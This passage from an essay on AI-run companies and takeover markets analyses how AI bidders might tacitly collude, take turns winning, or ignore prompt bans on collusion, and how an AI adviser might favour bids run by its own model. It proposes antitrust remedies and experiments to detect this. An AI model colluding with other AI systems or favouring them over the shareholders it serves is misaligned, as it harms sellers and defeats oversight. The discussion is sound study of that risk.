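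If the factor is below 1, useful work looks less rewarding to the controller than it would to an independent system, so the controller diverts more. The term −ℓα lowers the factor because diversion reduces wages, which offsets some of the clients' lost profit. The last term raises it because a disaster would hit all the controller's clients, and the controller takes this into account.

Whether independent systems or a single controller would divert more capacity depends on the risk of a common disaster. With the settings of Pinter's numerical example and no such risk, the formulas give 33 percent for independent systems and 49 percent for a single controller. If diverting all capacity would bring a 63 percent chance of losing half of everyone's income, independent systems divert 38 percent and a single controller 24 percent. One AI system behind every company could therefore divert less than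 many would, for the same reason that the only fishing company on a lake has an interest in leaving some fish.

A shared AI controller would be a poor substitute for a takeover market. The model contains no takeovers, but its assumptions suggest that if one client bought another, the premium would only move money between two companies whose profits the controller adds together. The controller would have no reason to prefer a price of $100 a share to $71, although the target's shareholders would. It also wouldn't replace a bad manager, because it would be managing both companies itself.

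### Copying a good manager

Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answered that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied. An AI-run company, however, could copy its whole management.

The ability to copy AI managers helps takeovers in one way. A bidder with an excellent AI manager could install a copy at the target on the first day and show investors how the same system had performed elsewhere. But the bidder could also use a copy to open a competing business without buying the target. Customers would benefit, but the badly run company would lose business instead of receiving a bid. Its shares might fall from $70 to $40, and its shareholders would never receive a takeover premium.

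Copying could also leave fewer bidders. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies grow when organizing work internally is cheaper than buying it from others. Copies of one AI system could coordinate very cheaply, so Patel expects companies to become much larger. In the auction example, going from five independent bidders to two costs sellers $10 a share. The remaining companies would also be harder for anyone to buy.

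Patel doesn't think one company would necessarily absorb the whole economy, because a company that grows too large may pursue internal targets that no longer match what customers want. Following Gwern, Patel relies on profits and losses to test those targets from outside. This test works as long as customers can go elsewhere. A company that has absorbed its rivals can be profitable while performing badly, because its customers have no alternative.

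*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, describes an economy that drifts towards conglomerates because the largest companies have the most data on good management. Regulators then break up the conglomerates more willingly than in the past, because a break-up now reduces efficiency less. That is plausible if each part can keep a full copy of the AI manager. But five companies split from one conglomerate would then have identical managers, so as bidders they would have very little to offer one another's shareholders.

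### What antitrust law could reach

Bidders who agree to keep prices down are committing bid rigging, which at times made up more than half of American antitrust cases, particularly in the 1980s, according to *A Small Collusion is All You Need*. If AI-run bidders exchanged messages about who would buy which company, prosecutors could use those messages as evidence. A company could not easily blame its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

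The law is weaker when bidders reach the same result separately. As Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two systems that each learn to avoid bidding wars may never make one. Telling the systems not to collude may not help either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested remedies in a simulated market and, by Lee's account, found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

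Regulators have more room to act before collusion starts. Keppo and colleagues point to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, which targeted information sharing between competitors. They also suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should check whether it would give competitors the same objectives. Regulators could do the same for takeovers, since a purchase that puts two of the last three independent bidders under one AI system affects the price of every company they might have bought.

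Xu and colleagues recommend counting independent decision-makers, because honest bidders who think alike can be impossible to tell apart from conspirators. In one cryptocurrency market, they traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. In takeovers, the count would have to go beyond legal ownership, because five unrelated companies might all get their valuations from one model. Regulators could require each bidder to disclose which model and version set its price, who instructed the model, and which other bidders used the same supplier.

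### What would settle the question

Records like these would let researchers compare contests between bidders using the same model with contests between bidders using different ones. Researchers would also need to know which companies the bidders examined and decided not to pursue, because bidders who take turns don't bid against each other, so there are no losing bids to study. Real contests would take years to accumulate, and bidders who choose the same model may be alike in other ways that affect how they bid.

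An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could auction several thousand simulated companies to pairs of AI bidders, with improvements spread evenly from 0 to 1, and randomly assign each pair to use the same model or different ones. Some pairs would meet once and others repeatedly. If the bidders competed, sellers would receive about 0.33 on average when the bidders' valuations were independent and about 0.5, the full average improvement, when they were identical. A price close to zero would mean the bidders were holding back. If prices were that low only among pairs that met repeatedly, the most likely explanation would be that the bidders were taking turns winning.

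Researchers could test for favoritism by asking an AI adviser to choose between two all-cash bids for a company, then swapping the labels showing which model runs each bidder and asking again. An adviser acting only in shareholders' interests would recommend the same bid both times. The bids would need to be all cash because shareholders who kept a stake might have reason to prefer one model as a manager.
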